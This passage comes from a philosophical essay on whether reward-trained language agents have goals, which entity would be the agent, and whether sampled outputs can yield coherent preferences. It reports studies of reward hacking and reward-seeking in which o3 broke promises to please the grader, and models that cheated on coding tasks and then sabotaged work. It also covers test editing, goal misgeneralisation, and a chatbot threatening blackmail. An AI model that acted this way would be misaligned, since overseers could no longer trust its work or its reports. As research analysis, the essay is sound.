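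Alternatively, a grader could score each turn separately. Suppose reading a file scores 0.3, because it hasn't fixed anything yet, while a confident rewrite scores 0.8. Training then makes the model more likely to choose the rewrite, even if rewrites usually lead to a failing test. Within a turn, an early token can get credit for setting up a good explanation, because the score arrives only after the last token. But the first turn gets no credit for success on the third.

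Finally, developers could reward only the final result, giving 1 if the test passes after the third turn and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 60% of attempts that begin with reading pass, compared with 20% of those that begin with a guess. The average reward is 0.4. A common method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and uses the difference to strengthen or weaken every move in the attempt. A pass therefore counts as +0.6 and a failure as −0.4:

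average effect on reading = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × (−0.4) = +0.2

average effect on guessing = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.2

Reading becomes more likely even though nobody rewarded it directly, and the algorithm doesn't need to know why reading helps. A useless move will sometimes become more likely because it was part of a successful attempt, but over many attempts such increases and decreases tend to cancel out. Butlin discusses a similar method, Monte Carlo control, which averages the total reward that followed each action. He considers it sufficient for agency, although the system need not represent where its actions lead.

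The same arithmetic would favour editing the test, if the agent could do that and the program checked only whether the test passed.

### Butlin's verdict on language agents

A base model is not an agent by Butlin's standard. Its outputs didn't affect its inputs during pretraining, so it had no opportunity to learn to choose tokens for their later effects. It might benefit from doing so when it writes a long text, because each token becomes part of its next input.

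Butlin's later paper "The Agency in Language Agents" considers systems built on such models. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, it examines whether a system modifies itself in response to information about its goals, in ways that make it more likely to achieve them through several steps. Such self-modification could include learning in the context or in stored notes while the weights stay fixed.

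Butlin considers a chatbot without further training a borderline case, because it is unclear whether the model learns from its context systematically enough. He counts a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback as an agent, with the reservation that the training covers one response at a time rather than whole conversations. He also accepts the "generative agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023, which are 25 characters in a simulated town. Software gives each character a memory and a list of goals, and periodically has the language model draw lessons from recent events. The clearest case is Reflexion, a type of language agent that evaluates its own attempts and applies what it finds to later ones. A coding agent trained on final results should also qualify, since it learned from the outcomes of many steps and can adjust its approach when a test fails.

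Butlin thinks these language agents can have goals, but he doubts that they have desires. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds but sees nothing good in doing so. People normally use their desires in practical reasoning and revise them to fit together, whereas the designers of the generative agents fixed the agents' goals.

Suppose developers record DQN's moves and train a second network by supervised learning to copy them. The two might behave identically, but Butlin's emphasis on history has the awkward consequence that only DQN counts as an agent. The case is realistic, because developers train smaller language models on the outputs of larger ones. An interpretationist would ascribe the same goal to both systems if they adjust in the same way when circumstances change. Their histories are still useful evidence, because the copy may fail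 in situations that the recordings didn't cover. Butlin accepts that "goal" has several uses and offers his account as one of them.

In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner asks why the weight updates of reinforcement learning would build the machinery for planning if those of pretraining do not. Researchers were already calling reinforcement learning systems agents by 1995, before deep learning, so the name is not evidence that they plan. One reader replied that prediction corrects the network at every token, which leaves little room for longer-term goals. The reader argued that a single reward after many steps leaves much more room, and that the network can earn it only by learning useful intermediate steps. Turner leans towards the view that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine abilities from pretraining in pursuit of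 goals, but he thinks this needs evidence.

### Being shaped by reward and wanting it

If reinforcement learning produces goals, the obvious candidate is reward itself. Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes as the view that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising a reward signal. Someone who accepts this view could easily assume that a trained system wants reward.

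*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training a system with reward does not necessarily make it pursue reward. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the weights. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are mostly about rubbish and bins. The robot may later discover that the button produces reward, but training has never strengthened any tendency to pursue the button. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

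Turner disputes the objection that training, by selecting the systems that earn the most reward, should eventually select those that want reward. He replies that evolution selected organisms for spreading their genes without producing organisms that have this as their goal. He also imagines a training environment in which the goal is always the only red object. Selecting for reward there equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so one cannot tell from a high score which of the three the system pursues.

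These replies show that a system trained on reward need not want it, but they don't show that it probably won't. Turner restricts his essay to certain algorithms, and says he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Pretraining text includes discussion of graders, rewards and cheating in exams, so the model's early attempts at a task may include reasoning about what the grader checks. If that reasoning helps an attempt succeed, training will strengthen it just as it strengthens reading the test.

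### Goals that happened to coincide with reward

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that coincided with the intended one during training, then competently pursues it in situations where the two differ. In an early experiment, Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere in tests, the agent could still get through the level, but it headed for the end instead of the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this case to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the developers have specified the reward correctly.

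In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the problem more systematically. They trained small networks to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in an 8-by-8 maze. Agents received a reward of +1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Of the 108 main agents, 12 learned one target and 96 learned two in sequence. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in new mazes, including objects with colours and shapes the agents had never seen, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

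The agents' choices between two objects were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training told them how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score, similar to a chess rating. For 89.73% of the held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Features of the first target kept some of their value after the second stage of training, even when they no longer earned reward. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what an agent preferred.

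Solving mazes is very different from repairing software, and these networks never learned language. But developers also train language models in stages, so the final stage may not fully determine what the models pursue.

### What reward-trained language models pursue

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning often learned to earn reward by exploiting loopholes in four specially designed games, without being told to. This behavior alone doesn't show what their goal is, because a model may have learned a particular trick, or it may work out what the grader rewards and do that.

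Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these possibilities by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. They used training documents because a model might recognise a test if its prompt described the grader's preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

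They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

The 9% is as informative as the 87%, because a model whose only goal was to finish its tasks would have broken the promise in both cases, and one that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The gap between the copies is more reliable than either figure alone, since the documents may have made both copies think more about honesty. The effect also appeared in choices of coding style, which have no moral stakes. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's preferences had more influence on average as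 training went on.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model's behaviour depend on what it thinks earns reward, but it doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues the grader's approval only to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who examined o3's reasoning at the end of such training concludes, "we can't tell what it is".

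Reward-seeking may also be limited to certain settings. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* includes the objection that everyday experience with these models doesn't fit the hypothesis that they seek reward everywhere. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as specific to a particular kind of task. A model might reason about graders when a coding task resembles its training, but not in ordinary conversation.

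A result from Anthropic supports Turner's point that reward alone doesn't determine what a system learns. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to cheat in coding environments also engaged in sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. One remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present the cheating as acceptable. Models trained this way could earn the same reward for the same cheating without learning to misbehave as widely.

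### Could prediction alone be enough?

*instrumentality makes agents agenty* agrees with Butlin that training on prediction gives a model no apparent incentive to act for results beyond a single prediction. But much of the text that models learn from was written by people pursuing goals, and a network will predict a programmer's next command better if it represents what the programmer is trying to achieve. If a harness then runs the predicted commands, they may repair a broken function, though this leaves open whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character it is playing.

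Developers can also use prediction deliberately. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes training a model to predict records of actions, their results and the rewards that followed. At the start of a new task, the developers can specify a high reward and let the model continue the record. Suppose there are 100 records of the date repair, with the same pass rates as before. Fifty begin with reading, of which 30 pass, and fifty begin with a guess, of which 10 pass. When the context specifies a pass, an accurate predictor will begin with reading 75% of the time (30 out of 40), up from 50%, even though no reward has changed its weights.

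This method can mistake correlation for causation. If good programmers happen to read the test first but would have succeeded anyway, the predictor will still favour reading it. Reinforcement learning would let the model try the task with and without reading the test first, and find that reading it makes no difference.

Butlin similarly allows that a chatbot could act instrumentally if it could predict how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluate the resulting conversations, and choose its reply accordingly. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he adds that reinforcement learning systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons. Training on prediction can provide such a model, but something else has to determine which outcomes count as better.

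A prediction might also help cause what it predicts. If a widely read forecast says that petrol will run short, drivers may fill their tanks and cause the shortage. This can't happen in ordinary pretraining, because the text already exists and the network's guesses can't change it. It could happen if developers repeatedly retrained a model on news that its forecasts had influenced. The algorithm would correct the forecasts that failed and leave the others unchanged, so the model might drift towards self-fulfilling ones. Each correction would still treat the news as fixed and wouldn't reward a forecast for having changed it. But if the developers kept whichever version predicted best over several rounds, they could unintentionally select for influence on the news.

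## Which thing would be the agent: the model, the character or the conversation?

If training has given a coding agent the goal of making a test pass, something must have that goal. It could be the model, the trained network that serves many other users at the same time, or the character that the network produces, such as the polite assistant called Claude. It could also be the single conversation in which the code gets fixed, or the whole system of model, harness, tools and saved notes. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) calls this the individuation problem and points out that it arises even for someone who regards the mental states of language models as a useful fiction.

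### A player of many parts

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a base model has no character or goals of its own, although the model seems the natural candidate for the agent because training changes only its weights. If the system prompt describes a helpful assistant, the model continues the text as such an assistant probably would, which the paper calls role-play. As the conversation grows, it adds to that description or overrides it, so a user can move the model into a different role, even by accident. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened to blackmail a user and also claimed to be in love with one. Rogue computers and rejected lovers are both common characters in the text that such models learn from.

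An actor studies a single part in advance, but a language model does not, so Shanahan and colleagues also describe the model as a simulator that can produce any number of characters, or simulacra. The idea comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay published under the name Janus. At any point, many characters fit the text so far, and the model's probabilities reflect all of them. Each sampled word then makes some of them less likely. On this account, a simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals but the simulator has none, and a user who tricks a chatbot into abusive language has brought out a nastier character rather than the model's true self.

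We can still explain a model's answers by ascribing beliefs and desires to the character. Suppose the model's training data ends before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and it answers that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues would say the model is playing a truthful character who believes what a well-informed person believed after France won in 2018.

The difference between playing a part and taking real actions shrinks once the model has tools. If a chatbot playing a swindler persuades someone to send real money, that person loses the money. Similarly, if a character's goal guides two hundred edits to a program, an interpretationist will still attribute a goal to something. On the role-play account, the goal belongs to the character rather than the model.

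### Does post-training fix one character?

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and warned that further training might break down the distinction between simulator and simulacrum. Developers now train models to have a particular character. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, a prompt can change how a model behaves, but the effect isn't stable. Character training is meant to put a stable persona into the weights, so that it is present in every conversation.

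Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Much of their evidence concerns how training generalises. For example, models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest that the training made the models more likely to portray the sort of person who would slip flaws into someone's code. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

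Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They wrote five instructions for each role and asked 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the model's internal activity over the answers that fitted the role and calculated the directions along which these averages differed most.

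In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The model's ordinary behaviour lay only 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. On the other main directions, it was at least 27% from either end.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to this position. Requests for code or practical instructions kept them near it, while conversations about the model's own workings, or with emotionally vulnerable users, moved them away. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted away from it and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When they limited how far the models' internal activity could move along the main direction, the models gave fewer harmful responses without losing ability, so the direction does influence behaviour. However, all three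 models are much smaller than the leading ones and may be easier to move from this position.

These results partly support the role-play account. The base version of Gemma had nearly the same main directions, so the range of characters probably comes from pretraining. But the characters no longer have equal status, because the model returns to one of them by default in otherwise unrelated conversations. A lasting goal could belong to that character, as long as nothing in the conversation moves the model away from it.

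Some of the Assistant's preferences also appear when the model is writing the user's words. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that said the task would be a probability problem if a coin came up heads and a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, some of which swapped heads and tails, the model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

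A model that merely simulated the user would have no reason to favour one side of the coin. Marks and colleagues consider three explanations. The model itself may have acquired the preferences and use the Assistant as a mask. It may have learned to predict situations in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes. They do not think the evidence settles the question, but they note that outside the chat format the model's text usually resembles a base model's, with no sign of a lasting goal. They also think much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no character.

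### The conversation as the agent

Chalmers asks what we could be talking to when we talk to a language model. Beckmann and Butlin report that he looks for a single system that processes our words, produces the replies and lasts through the conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires should also be coherent, and they should be the ones we ascribe to it.

He rejects the model because it is an abstract mathematical function that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process a user's first message in New York, the second in Texas and the third in California, while each chip handles many other people's conversations at the same time.

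Chalmers concludes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. An online shopping basket is similar, since it keeps its contents when the shop moves it between servers. The simplest such entity is a virtual instance, which is one model running in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. But some services switch models midway, for instance when a question needs more reasoning. Chalmers therefore prefers a thread, a series of steps in which each receives the conversational history of the last. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes him describing this connection as roughly a relation of memory. He compares it to the television series *Severance*, in which one body houses a person who remembers only work and another who remembers only home.

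Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman are interpretationists. According to Beckmann and Butlin, they look for entities whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The whole model fails this test, because the agent in one conversation may be trying to repair a function while the agent in another is trying to make a sonnet rhyme. A single conversation is much easier to predict, so it is the better candidate for having these desires.

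Jonathan Birch argues that even within a conversation, the lasting partner is an illusion, because each step shares only a transcript and similar weights with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that far more carries over. As the network processes each token, it stores vectors that encode an interpretation of that token in context, and it retrieves the relevant ones when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin think this also favours the virtual instance over the thread, because a different model could not simply take over the stored vectors and would receive only the text.

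The links depend on the transcript more than these numbers suggest, because if the software discards the stored vectors, it can recompute them by running the same weights over the same text. Birch could therefore say that the transcript and the weights already contain everything. But a goal only requires that what the agent does at step 200 depends on how it interpreted step 1, and the links provide that dependence.

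A conversation in which the character changes is a harder case for Chalmers. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* points out that if a user tells the assistant to act as a villain, its apparent beliefs will change at once, although the thread continues. Beckmann and Butlin regard two further candidates, the instance-persona and the model-persona, as promising. As the names suggest, the first is a character within one conversation, and the second is a character that belongs to the model across conversations.

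### Doubts about a stable identity

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that a language agent has the stable identity that agency requires. We must be able to tell an agent from its environment and describe it without contradiction, and it must remain the same agent during a run and from one run to another. Language models make these conditions hard to meet. A model keeps no record between calls, may answer the same prompt differently, and can change its behaviour when someone slightly rewords the request. The coding agent also receives its instructions and the files it is working on in the same stream of tokens, so a line in a file could change what it is trying to do.

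Perrier and Bennett argue that memory and tools reduce these problems but don't solve them. Saved notes are only more context, which the model may contradict, and two agents can use the same model and overlapping notes. People and companies vary too, but a person remains the same person however anyone describes her, and legal institutions maintain a company's identity.

Perrier and Bennett's point about record-keeping is a stronger objection to treating the model as the agent than to treating the conversation as one, because the conversation carries its own history. They also demand sameness across runs, which no human has ever had to show. Nobody can rerun a programmer's week, and if someone could, she might choose a different repair. They warn too that a single contradictory token can derail a plan, yet coding agents complete tasks that take hundreds of tool calls. It seems that the stability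 of a given agent has to be measured, as they themselves recommend. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) takes up that proposal.

### A thousand copies and a page of notes

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of the coding agent. It tells half to correct the date function and leave the tests alone, and the other half to keep the function and change the tests. One copy fills its context before it finishes. It saves a note that the leap-year rule is correct, the tests are untouched and two other functions still fail. The harness then clears the context and restarts the model with only the note.

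| Candidate | A thousand copies with conflicting instructions | One task continued from a note |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One agent with contradictory goals, or with only the general goal of following instructions | The same agent, even if the note is lost |
| Character | One assistant in a thousand places, helping people who want different things | The same agent, if the same character returns |
| Conversation | A thousand agents, each with its own goal | A new agent that inherits a task |
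| Whole system | A thousand agents, or one that works against itself if the copies share files and memory | The same agent with a poorer memory |

For the thousand copies, the conversation is the most useful thing to treat as the agent. To predict whether a copy will edit the test, we need to know its instructions, and we learn almost nothing from the other 999 copies. The character is more useful for predicting what the copies have in common, such as refusing to write malware. Some of a single system's goals may therefore belong to the conversation and others to the character.

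The conversation is a weaker candidate for the agent when the task continues from a note. Chalmers's definition of a thread doesn't clearly apply, because the new context contains a summary instead of the history. Codex shortens its history in a similar way during ordinary work, so a strict reading of the definition would split one repair among several successive agents. It makes more sense to identify a context agent with the running task, and to say that it survives a cleared context if the notes record its goal and enough of its progress to continue. On this view, if the note leaves out the instruction not to touch the tests and the agent then edits them, the same agent has forgotten an instruction, rather than a new agent never having received it.

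Whether behaviour counts as inconsistent also depends on which thing is the agent. If one copy of the model restores a test that another has just changed, either the model is undoing its own work or two agents with different instructions are in conflict. Correcting the function on Monday and editing the test in a new conversation on Tuesday shows a reversed preference only if the same agent acted on both days. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the preferences of any next-word predictor must be intransitive, but the conflicting choices might belong to different context agents.

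Dividing a system into several agents can also hide a fault. Marks and colleagues imagine developers training a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might portray a character, Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it might usually portray Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob is sincere, but the system still conceals information it could have given the user.

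This kind of division, taken far enough, removes every inconsistency. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens. An agent that lasted for one token could never contradict itself, but it couldn't have a stable preference either. Experimenters therefore have to decide which candidate the preferences belong to before they count contradictions. Asking each question in a fresh conversation tests the model or its default character. To test a context agent, experimenters have to present the choices within one running task.

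## Can a system that samples its words have coherent preferences?

Suppose a coding agent is given two options at a time. It corrects the date function rather than ask the user, asks the user rather than edit the test, and edits the test rather than correct the function. No ranking of the three options fits these choices. Goldstein argues that language models will always be prone to such cycles because they choose by predicting text, and that this casts doubt on whether they can be agents. The argument relies on theorems that connect consistent choices with expected utility.

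### From choices to utilities

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The axioms are:

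- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to one with the same chance of B, as long as the two lotteries are otherwise identical.

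These axioms let us measure utility from preferences. In the earlier example, the coding agent was indifferent between asking the user and a repair with a 60% chance of success, so we could work out that asking was worth 6 to it.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers cases where the probabilities aren't given. The agent chooses between acts whose consequences depend on the state of the world. If it would rather bet on the function being faulty than on the test being faulty, for the same prize, we can infer that it thinks the function is more likely to be at fault. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, we can represent it as maximising expected utility, with credences and utilities both derived from those preferences.

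Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that Savage's theorem concerns preferences between every conceivable pair of acts, whereas an experimenter sees only a finite number of choices. Economists have since proved similar theorems for finite records. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on fruit each day. On Monday, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she buys two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys four apples and two pears. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8. If she always likes having more fruit, no utility function can explain both purchases. Andrews notes that if a record of choices passes a test of this kind, no further test of the same record could show that the choices were irrational by that standard.

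The most radical interpretationists Goldstein describes hold that having credences and utilities is just being representable as maximising expected utility. This gives interpretationism a precise test that requires no knowledge of what goes on inside a system. But the theorems show only that an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. A program that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet has a complete and transitive ranking, yet few people would say that it wants anything.

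### Money pumps and Dutch books

The theorems don't show that anyone ought to obey the axioms. Philosophers have tried to show this by arguing that people who violate them will accept a series of trades or bets that leaves them worse off for certain.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for C for one cent, then C for B for another cent, then B for A for a third. The agent accepts each offer, and this series of trades, called a money pump, leaves it with A again but three cents poorer.

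An agent that knows the whole series of trades in advance can escape this simple version. It knows that if it holds B, it will swap it for A. Swapping C for B would then leave it with A, and it prefers C to A, so it will refuse that trade. It pays one cent to exchange A for C and then stops. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore focuses on agents who know in advance what choices they will face, and it claims to find compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. A language model that receives each offer in a new conversation can't foresee the later offers, so even the simple pump may work on it.

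Dutch books do the same for credences. Bruno de Finetti proved that someone can avoid every Dutch book if and only if their credences fit the rules of probability. The loss matters because it reveals an inconsistency, even though few people will ever meet a bookmaker who exploits their credences and, as David Lewis pointed out, anyone who does can refuse to bet. If A and B can't both happen, a bet on "A or B" pays the same as separate bets on A and on B combined, so someone who values the single bet differently from the pair is assigning two values to the same payoff.

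### A cycle from four orderings

Goldstein imagines asking a language model to choose between two of three actions, in a separate conversation for each pair. The model's token probabilities reflect its uncertainty about which ordering of the three actions the answer will express:

| Ordering, best first | Probability | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
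| B, C, A | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | No | No | Yes |
| Total probability of "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With greedy decoding, the model always gives the more likely answer, so it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. These choices are intransitive even though each ordering in the table is transitive. (One sentence in the paper misprints the total for the orderings that favour A over B as 0.8 instead of 0.6.)

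Greedy decoding works here like a majority vote among ten people, four of whom hold the first ordering. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when every voter's preferences are consistent. As *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out, this can happen with just three voters who have different rankings.

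Sampling tokens at random makes the model's preferences less coherent, because it chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over A 40% of the time. A trader could charge it for swapping A for B and charge it again for swapping back. If the trader repeats each offer until the model accepts, leading the model once around Goldstein's cycle takes five offers on average.

### A loss of 40 dollars

Goldstein's second example concerns forecasts. Suppose that A and B can't both happen, and that the model divides its probability between three hypotheses about how likely they are:

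| Hypothesis | Model's probability | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, because the chances it gives A and B add up to the chance it gives "A or B". When someone asks the model how likely A is, the most probable answer is 30%, at 0.4, and for B it is 40%. But the second and third hypotheses both give "A or B" a chance of 30%, so the most probable answer for "A or B" is 30%, at 0.6, even though the most probable answers for A and B add up to 70%.

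Suppose the model trades $100 bets at the prices its answers imply. It buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30, so it starts $40 down. If A or B occurs, the model collects $100 on one of its bets and pays out $100 on the bet it sold. If neither occurs, none of the bets pays out, so the model loses $40 in every case. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest loss that a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar of stakes. Here that loss is about 13 cents, because the three bets' stakes total $300.

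A person with the same uncertainty about the chances could avoid this by averaging the hypotheses. Her credence in A would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%. The same calculation gives 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". At these prices, she would pay a total of $46 for the first two bets and receive $46 for the third. Goldstein thinks that a language model cannot average in this way, since it picks the most likely answer or draws one at random.

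### What the argument assumes

Both examples assume that the model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning they reflect a single set of probabilities for what the sentences mean. Goldstein supports this ideal with the "reversal curse". Some models that learned the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" couldn't answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" This failure looks like a defect, and it was much less common in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.

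A model could violate semantic coherence to give coherent answers. After choosing between A and B and between B and C, it might adjust its probabilities for A and C to match those choices. Goldstein replies that this would make the model worse at predicting text, because the texts it learned from include people who rank the options differently.

Actual models often lack the structure that Goldstein assumes. If a model's choices come from a mixture of transitive orderings, then for any three options:

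probability of A over B + probability of B over C − probability of A over C ≤ 1

Goldstein's example meets this condition, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 60 sets of choices by five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. Only 13 sets fitted such a mixture, while 36 fitted a single ordering if each choice only had to follow it at least half the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found more support for mixtures in seven other models, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. But they pooled answers to differently worded prompts, and Wasson and colleagues found that averaging sets of choices can make them fit a mixture when the separate sets don't. These results challenge Goldstein's account of how models choose, but they hardly show that the choices are coherent.

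The assumption that probabilities are spread out is more important. If the ordering A, B, C had a probability of 0.6 in the first example, it would determine the result of every comparison, and greedy decoding would produce no cycle however the remaining probability was divided. A cycle also can't occur among three options if one of them never comes last. For example, if every ordering the coding agent considers possible puts asking the user first or second, its likeliest choices won't form a cycle, even if it is very unsure whether to correct the function or edit the test. Goldstein accepts that much depends on how far the orderings disagree, so the "never" in the paper's title is stronger than the examples support.

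Goldstein gives two reasons to expect spread-out probabilities. Training text contains many different answers to questions about likelihood and preference, so a good predictor won't put all its probability on one of them. Developers also tend to train models in ways that discourage extreme predictions. Both reasons are plausible for a base model.

### Keeping the earlier answers in view

In both examples, each question comes in a separate conversation. Goldstein agrees that the argument no longer applies if the model can see its earlier answers. After writing that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, a good predictor should write 70% for "A or B". The result would be a context agent with coherent credences, even though the underlying model still had none.

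The same applies to preferences, but the order of the questions can then determine what the agent prefers. If the model with the four orderings first chooses A over B, this rules out the two orderings that put B above A. The ordering A, B, C now has a probability of two thirds, and C, A, B has one third. When the model next compares B and C, it chooses B, which leaves only A, B, C, so A comes first. If someone instead asks it to compare A and C first, it chooses C, which leaves three equally likely orderings. Two of these put B above A, so it then chooses B over A, and A comes last.

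Both context agents are coherent, but we might hesitate to say that the second dislikes A, since one different question at the start would have made A its favourite. Goldstein asks whether a person would have rational beliefs and desires if her bets were coherent only when she remembered her earlier ones. Goldstein also compares this kind of consistency to resolute choice, which involves commitment as well as preference. The agent's choices would at least be predictable for the rest of the conversation. Andrews recommends testing a model's consistency within one assigned role, since answers in different roles need not agree.

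A context agent may be coherent while the company that runs it loses money. If a thousand conversations draw on the same bank account, a trader can make one offer in each, and no agent will see the whole series. Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system. However, the system's harness could defeat the simplest pumps by recording every trade and showing the record to each agent. It could also ask the model for its three hypotheses and calculate the average with ordinary code. Goldstein's results concern what a model writes when asked a question directly, and a language agent includes much more than those answers.

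### Hidden beliefs and a ghost

Another reply is that a model might have coherent credences and utilities inside it, whatever it writes. Researchers have looked for credences in both token probabilities and internal activity. Goldstein objects that beliefs must combine with desires to cause action, as they do when a person compares how good the results of each act would be. A language model instead produces a word because that word is probable.

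Goldstein adds that probabilities and expected utilities combine differently. If correcting the function has an expected utility of 7 and asking has one of 6, then "correcting it or asking" has an expected utility between 6 and 7, whereas the probability that the agent does one or the other is the sum of the two probabilities. Goldstein is right that token probabilities therefore can't be expected utilities, but they may still depend on them, just as nerve signals carry out people's choices without being expected utilities. A network could compare 7 with 6 internally and then give the word "correct" a probability of 0.99.

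Goldstein accepts that something like this is possible in principle, and illustrates it with a thought experiment in which you are trapped inside a language model and can control only its token probabilities. You still have your own beliefs and desires, but Goldstein thinks you couldn't prevent the model from accepting losing bets. It isn't clear why you couldn't. You could put nearly all the probability on "21 dollars" when someone asks for the price of a bet on A, on "25 dollars" for B and on "46 dollars" for "A or B". You would fail only if something kept the probabilities spread out. The obstacle would then be the way the model was trained, not the fact that it assigns probabilities to words.

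### Reasoning first

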